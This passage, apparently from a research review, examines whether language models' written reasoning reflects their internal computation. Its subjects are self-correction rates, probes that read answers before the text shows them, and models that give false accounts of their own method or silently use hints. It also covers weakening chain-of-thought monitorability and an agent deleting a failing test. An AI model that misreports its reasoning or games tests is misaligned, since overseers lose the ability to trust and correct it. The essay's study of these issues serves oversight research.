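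The researchers read 30 failures by a model with 70 billion parameters. In 29, the model corrected itself at least once, but only on details of what it was already working on. In 28 of the 30, it never returned to the question it was supposed to answer. In 16 of 30 successes, the model explicitly identified that it was on the wrong question. A model can therefore make real corrections without fixing its main mistake, and someone who read only the corrections in a failed trace might think it was being careful.

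These passages are artificial, since models rarely switch from polynomials to photosynthesis on their own. But the experiment is some of the best evidence that the words of a correction can affect a model's answer. When Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" after a planted wrong solution, or after a full solution to a slightly different question, accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points but remained at most about half of what the models achieved without the planted text. A general instruction to look out for mistakes made almost no difference.

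### Asking a model to review its answer

Software can also prompt a model to correct itself instead of waiting for it to do so. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had each model solve a problem, then ran it again with an added sentence saying that it needed to reconsider. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 32.2% to 40.6% and Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points, but Meta's Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2.

Whether a review helps depends on how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right ones it spoils. If `a` is the accuracy before the review, `f` the share of wrong answers that it fixes and `s` the share of right answers that it spoils, then

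```
accuracy after review = a + (1 − a) × f − a × s
```

The review helps only if `f / s` is greater than `a / (1 − a)`, where `a` is the share of answers that were right before the review, `f` is the share of wrong answers the model fixes, and `s` is the share of right answers it spoils. If the model was right half the time, `f` only has to be greater than `s`, but if it was right 90% of the time, `f` has to be more than nine times `s`.

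The paper's counts make it possible to work out both rates for the maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 34% | 17% | +6.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 22% | 37% | −4.2 points |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at about the same rate as it fixed wrong ones. It improved overall because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A reader would have little reason to trust one of its revised answers merely because the model had reconsidered. Some of the gains may also come from having a second attempt and more tokens, rather than from the request to reconsider.

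A more detailed request may work better. Chen and colleagues first looked at the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, a model from Alibaba, make after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed five wrong answers, all of them formatting errors. QwQ's fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after that answer and prompted the model to work out what had caused the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This fixed 43 of them.

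In one of its unprompted successes, DeepSeek-R1 found that its triangle's area of 81 contradicted the problem, which gave an area of 288 for just part of the triangle. It traced the error to coordinates it had taken from code meant only for drawing the diagram, and it started again without them. A reader can check each part of this correction against the problem, so it is much better evidence than a bare "let me double-check".

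Fixing 43 of 62 is impressive, but every case started with a wrong answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how many right answers the same prompt would spoil. DeepSeek-R1 got 87% of the problems right on the researchers' main set of competition questions. At that accuracy, a prompt that fixed 69% of the errors would still lower overall accuracy if it spoiled more than about one right answer in ten. Asking for the cause of an error also reveals that the answer is wrong. Rerunning the failed cases without the prompt might have fixed some of them too.

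Repeating the review many times doesn't reliably help more. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answer medical questions, then review their own reasoning as a critic. If the model found a mistake, it wrote new reasoning and a new answer, and the process could repeat for up to ten rounds.

| Questions | GPT-4o before and after | GPT-4o-mini before and after |
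|---|---|---|
| US licensing exams (1,273) | 87.8%, 88.8% | 74.8%, 76.0% |
| Spanish specialist exams (244) | 91.4%, 90.6% | 79.1%, 79.1% |
| Research abstracts (500) | 70.8%, 69.0% | 71.6%, 69.6% |

These changes are small. GPT-4o's score on the Spanish exams fell by two questions. It accepted its first answer without revision more than 85% of the time on every set, and accuracy generally levelled off after a few rounds. A history with ten drafts is therefore not much better evidence of a well-considered answer than one with two.

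In these medical reviews, the model had nothing new to work from except its own earlier text. Outside feedback can add information the first draft lacked. Suppose a coding agent fails a test, changes one line, and then passes the same test. If nothing else changed, the record is good evidence that the new line fixed the failure, whatever explanation the agent gives. Even a message saying only that an answer is wrong helps, because on a question with four options it raises the chance of a correct guess from one in four to one in three.

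Someone reading a series of drafts should therefore look at what the model received between them. A failed test or a newly opened document can explain why the next draft differs. A request to look again prompts the model to write another draft but gives it no new reason to prefer a different answer.

### Newer models and other tasks

The researchers mostly used open models from 2024 and 2025, partly because companies often hide the full traces of closed models. Many of these models were small, and even DeepSeek-R1 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to those newer models. Stronger models get more first answers right, so their corrections have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. But they may also be better at telling which of their answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on MiniMax-M2,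 a newer model than DeepSeek-R1, and found that it monitored its own work more effectively.

Nearly all the tasks also had one correct answer that software could check, which the council sentence lacks. Reruns could still show whether the remark about fairness changed the sentence, but someone would have to read the council's minutes to decide whether the change improved it.

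## What a model settles without writing it down

A network also does a lot of computation that never appears in its trace, and some of it may determine the answer before the visible reasoning begins. If so, a reader could be wrong about where the thinking happens, whether the trace contains the changes that mattered, and whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

The first premise was that thinking happens where the record shows a pause. An ordinary language model can't pause, but its trace can contain a rough equivalent, a passage comparing the options before naming one. A reader could naturally assume that the model is still working out its answer during that passage.

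### Predicting the answer from part of a trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues tested this assumption on two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps of reasoning. They then tried three methods of predicting each model's final answer from the opening part of its trace.

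One was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity the answer the model would eventually give, whether right or wrong. It took in the activity at every token so far, weighted some tokens more than others, and produced a probability for each option.

The researchers also used forced answering, in which they cut the trace short and made the model choose a letter immediately, much as Hwang and colleagues did.

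For the last method, a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and judged which option the text favoured. It was told not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour any option.

Suppose the question is which metal is liquid at room temperature, and the options are tin (A), mercury (B), zinc (C) and lead (D). The results might look like this:

| Latest sentence in the trace | Probe | Forced answer | Text-only reader |
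|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me go through the options." | B, 97% | B | N/A |
| "Tin melts at about 232 degrees." | B, 97% | B | N/A |
| "So it has to be mercury." | B, 99% | B | B |

On the real recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the reader could identify the answer only later. On the science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

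To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast accuracy rose for each method as the trace went on. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over a trace while the reader's rises from 10% to 95%. The probe gains 15 points and the reader 85, so the gap measure is 0.70. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the gap is zero. These are the actual results:

| Model and comparison | Recall questions | Science questions |
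|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and reader | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer and reader | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe and reader | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, forced answer and reader | 0.334 | 0.185 |

A probe could read DeepSeek-R1's answers to recall questions from its internal activity long before they were clear from the text. On the science questions, the text and the internal activity became informative at almost the same rate. The difference between the two kinds of question is much smaller for GPT-OSS. Similar rates don't mean that the text contains everything the probe can read, because the probe can stay ahead by a constant amount.

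On a recall question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability hardly moved. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of text performative, which suggests a show for an audience. A more mundane explanation is that training rewarded long traces, so the model produces them even when a question doesn't need one.

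Most of the text on recall questions seems to have been unnecessary for getting the answer right. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy. But some of the remaining text did matter. On a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right in Python 2. The difference between the two versions came up in the trace at step 38, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

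### An answer can be readable before the model settles on it

A probe may succeed on easy questions without detecting anything like a decision. If a model will answer "mercury" 99 times out of 100 no matter what it writes first, any internal sign that it has the relevant fact will predict its answer. A person who knows some chemistry could make the same prediction from the question alone, but the text-only reader was told not to use its own knowledge. That restriction explains some of the gap between the probe and the reader.

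The probe did at least detect real information. It averaged 88% accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's recall traces, while the same kind of probe trained on random labels reached 28%, which is about chance. A simpler probe that used one token at a time reached only 32%, so the information seems to have been spread across many tokens.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) objects that an answer may be readable early even when the model would not yet give it if asked, or would abandon it after more computation. In that paper's experiments, the answer a model would give if interrupted usually became reliably correct only near the end of the trace. The forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* address part of this objection, because DeepSeek-R1 often gave its eventual answer to a recall question when the researchers interrupted it at the start. They don't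 show that the model would have kept that answer after reasoning further, and in the Python example it didn't.

A probe may also pick up the next few words instead of the final answer, a distinction that *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) investigates. If a model is about to write "Option B looks tempting", its activity may contain "B" for that reason alone. This could easily distort a probe's results halfway through a trace, but it is a less convincing explanation for success at the very beginning, when the next words are more likely to be "I need to recall the term".

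Other experiments differ on how early the answer is available. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer after each step of a trace. It typically became high and stable suddenly, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. But in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 5% of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually over the trace.

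These results are compatible because an answer can become stable before the end of a trace without being available at the start. Averaging across traces can also turn sudden jumps into a gradual rise if the jumps come at different points in different traces.

How early the probe becomes accurate depends on the model's ability as well as the question. Boppana and colleagues ran the recall questions on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace, while on the full model it was accurate almost immediately. A weak model may have to work out in writing what a strong one can simply recall, so the same sentences could be necessary reasoning in one trace and almost unnecessary in another.

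Human writers who plan the next word while typing the current one also do some of their thinking earlier than the record suggests. But a model's record is easier to misread, because the text it writes after settling on an answer can read like an argument for that answer, whereas a pause in a keystroke log is only an empty interval.

### Corrections and confidence

Boppana and colleagues also investigated whether models write corrections when they are unsure. The text-only reader labelled steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces that contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation, all of which count as corrections here. Of the 522 traces on the recall questions, the researchers then separated out 215 in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout.

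| Corrections per step | Confident throughout (215 traces) | Less confident (307 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All corrections | 0.020 | 0.045 |

A correction appeared about once in every 50 steps of the confident traces and once in every 22 steps of the others. GPT-OSS made more corrections overall but showed a similar difference, with about one in every 19 steps of confident traces and one in every 10 steps of the rest. So written corrections have some connection with the model's internal state.

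The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* makes a much stronger claim, that corrections appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. A twofold difference in rate doesn't support that. A less confident trace also doesn't have to contain a large shift, because the less confident group includes any trace in which the probability started at 85% and climbed steadily to 99%.

It is possible to work out how much a reader should conclude from one correction. Of the 522 traces, 307 were less confident, or 59%. Assume for now that all the traces have the same number of steps, and pick a step at random. If it turns out to be a correction, the odds that it came from a less confident trace rise in proportion to the two rates:

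```
odds before = 307 / 215               = 1.43   (59%)
odds after  = 1.43 × (0.045 / 0.020)  = 3.21   (76%)
```

The correction raises the probability from 59% to about 76%. This is useful evidence, but there is still almost a one in four chance that the probe was confident throughout.

The assumption of equal length is probably wrong. Boppana and colleagues report an overall rate of 0.038 corrections per step, which fits the two separate rates only if about 72% of all steps came from less confident traces. A correction would then have about an 85% chance of coming from a less confident trace, compared with 72% for a step picked at random. The correction is no stronger as evidence, because it multiplies the odds by 2.25 in both calculations.

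A reader usually has a whole trace, and a model has many chances to write "wait" in a long one. If every trace had 40 steps and corrections occurred independently, about 55% of the confident traces would contain at least one correction, compared with 84% of the others. Finding a correction would then raise the probability from 59% to only about 68%, while finding none would lower it to about 34%.

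The timing was even less clear, since neither changes in a model's internal preference nor written corrections consistently came first. Boppana and colleagues checked whether corrections occurred within ten steps of a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading probability. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after such a change as at other times, but the science questions didn't show this pattern. For GPT-OSS, the order seemed to depend on the questions and on how the researchers set the window and threshold.

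This seems to conflict with *First Try Matters*, in which, for most models, fewer than 2% of reflections corrected an answer. But a model can lose confidence in an answer and then regain it. If the probability of option B falls from 95% to 70%, the model may write "Wait, let me reconsider", find nothing wrong, and finish at 97%. The remark would be a real sign of doubt even though the answer stayed the same. Doubt would also help to explain why traces that changed approach were less accurate on maths in *The Illusion of Insight*.

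The studies also counted different things. Kang and colleagues included routine double-checks, while the reader in *Reasoning Theater* was told to be conservative and mark only real changes of course. A correction in that narrower sense is moderate evidence that the model was not fully certain at some point, but much weaker evidence that the correction changed the result.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

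The third premise also requires the record to contain the changes that mattered. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of this, because a writer who wants a line to rhyme and make sense may have to choose its last word before writing the rest.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a more readable network that imitates parts of the original and used it to find features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as a particular word. They then strengthened or suppressed those patterns in the original model to see whether its output changed.

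In one example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it ended in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word this way made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

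The planned word at the end of the line also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" feature helped produce "like", which leads into the comparison. Someone who read the couplet as a record of decisions would therefore get their order wrong, and would find no trace of the alternative, "habit".

This resembles pre-text, which can also leave no sign of rejected alternatives. But pre-text is a sequence of words that a writer can inspect, repeat aloud and revise. The model had two candidate words active at once, and the experiment gives no evidence that it drafted a line ending in "habit" and rejected it. It also did this while processing a single token, whereas a person can spend a minute on a difficult line.

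Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed planned words in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. Experiments on other models suggest this kind of planning is far from universal.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes predicted the rhyme noticeably better there than at later positions. The researchers then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. If the model was using a plan stored there, its rhyme should have changed.

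In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of the outputs. In every other model, including larger ones, the replacement had almost no effect. Although the rhyme information was readable at the line break, those models didn't use it there. They took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when producing the rhyming word.

*What's the plan?* (2026) found a similar difference between two smaller models. Researchers could steer the rhyme at the line break in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. According to *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

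The probes in *Reasoning Theater* likewise show that a model's activity contains enough information to predict the answer, but they don't show that the model uses this information to produce it. The paper's forced answers are better evidence of use, because the model itself has to produce them.

### Explanations that don't match the computation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and reply in one word. Internally, the model worked on the problem in two ways at once. One set of features estimated that the total was near 92, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model combined the two results and answered 95.

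When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in the activity that produced 95.

The model's explanation closely resembles those that Nisbett and Wilson collected. It fails their test for self-knowledge because anyone could have offered the same plausible reason without seeing how the model reached its answer. Similarly, skilled typists could take credit for corrections the computer had made, while their fingers slowed down after the original errors.

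But people's descriptions of a skill are usually more closely connected to the skill itself. Someone who says "I carried the one" probably learned to add that way and may have had the 1 in mind a moment earlier. If so, Ericsson and Simon would expect them to be able to report it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations and learned to do addition separately. Nothing in its training forced its explanation to match its method.

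The model also gave this explanation after it had answered. If it had written out the addition first, the carried 1 would have been part of its input and might have contributed to the answer. The example is a good reason to distrust a model's later explanation of a one-word answer, but a weaker reason to distrust working written before the answer.

Another of their examples does involve such working. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. Its internal activity suggested that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the cosine it wrote changed to match.

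When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine, the model correctly calculated 0.8 whatever answer the user suggested. The two traces would look much alike, since each states an intermediate value and then uses it. A reader could check whether 0.8 is the right cosine, but couldn't tell from the wording alone that the model had worked backwards in the cosine problem.

These are selected examples from one model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only part of the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that even a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work to analyse. The examples show that a model can misreport its computation, but not how often it does.

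### Hints that models use but don't mention

Hints make it easier to estimate how often a trace leaves out something important. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint. If the answer changes, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues used this method with multiple-choice questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to the summary of their results in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), reasoning models mentioned a hint in only 25 to 39% of the cases where they had demonstrably used one. A reader who assumed that those traces left out nothing important would usually be wrong.

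Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, extended the method to problems without answer options. They told GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that a professor had given the answer, and either stated it outright or gave a sum that the model had to work out. Here are the results for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, when the hint was correct:

| Model and hint | Accuracy | Traces that mention the hint |
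|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no hint | 17.5% | – |
| GPT-4o, answer stated | 47.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, two-operation sum | 25.5% | 14.3% |
| Gemini, no hint | 68.5% | – |
| Gemini, answer stated | 94.4% | 0% |
| Gemini, two-operation sum | 75.3% | 78.1% |

When the professor stated the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by about 30 points, so the hint must have changed at least about 30 in every 100 answers. Only about four in 100 traces mentioned the hint. Even if all of those traces came with changed answers, GPT-4o would have acknowledged the hint in only about one in seven of the answers that the hint changed.

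Gemini mentioned the hint far more often when the hint was a sum to work out than when the hint stated the answer. This fits the argument that models write down what they need as working memory. A model can copy a stated answer without writing about it, but a sum may be easier to use if the model writes out the working. GPT-4o showed the same pattern only weakly, so a harder hint doesn't guarantee that the model will mention it.

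The researchers also tried presenting the answer as restricted data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 70.8%, and it mentioned the hint in 3.1% of traces. But this hint included a request for a research assistant to remove the line before prompting the model. A model might reasonably take that as a reason not to mention the line, so the low figure may partly reflect an attempt to follow instructions.

Students in Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment also rarely mentioned what had influenced them. But a hint stays in the model's input throughout the trace, and the model can use it again at any step, so the short-term forgetting that Ericsson and Simon describe can't explain the omission.

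The researchers also asked for different things. The students had to explain their answers, and they gave other reasons. The models had to solve a problem and show their working, but were not asked to list everything that affected the answer. Leaving out a hint makes a trace incomplete, but doesn't by itself make any of the stated steps false. A trace can be incomplete and also contain false steps, as happened in Macar and colleagues' experiment with hints.

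In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to use a tool, such as an outside program. A probe of a model's internal activity could predict the decision very reliably before the model's output began, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning tokens. When the researchers pushed this activity towards the opposite decision, they reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. After a reversal, the reasoning trace often contained a justification for the new decision rather than objections to it.

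People who received the wrong photograph also gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. But the switch only misled them about their original choice, whereas changing a model's internal activity alters the decision itself and may also alter the considerations the model then writes about. The stated reasons might therefore have had some influence on what the model did next, even though they omitted the researchers' intervention.

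### Doing more without written reasoning

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models can do more before they write anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links better text prediction and some design changes to a greater ability to reason without a written trace. It also reports that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful outputs, can make them better at controlling what they put in a trace. Wang and colleagues expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

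The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from testing models before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes models that solve increasingly hard problems without showing their working. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

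Which tasks are hard depends on the model, and this weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model must use its trace as working memory on hard tasks. A science question that DeepSeek-R1 had to work through in writing might be closer to a recall question for a newer model. The newer model could still write a long and sensible trace, but the trace would no longer have to contain the steps that produced the answer.

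A model that can reason without text may still write some of its reasoning down, and that text can be useful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading models' traces detected misbehaviour better than watching their actions alone, and that longer traces were typically more informative. If a coding agent writes that it plans to delete a failing test, a supervisor can stop it without knowing what led to the plan.
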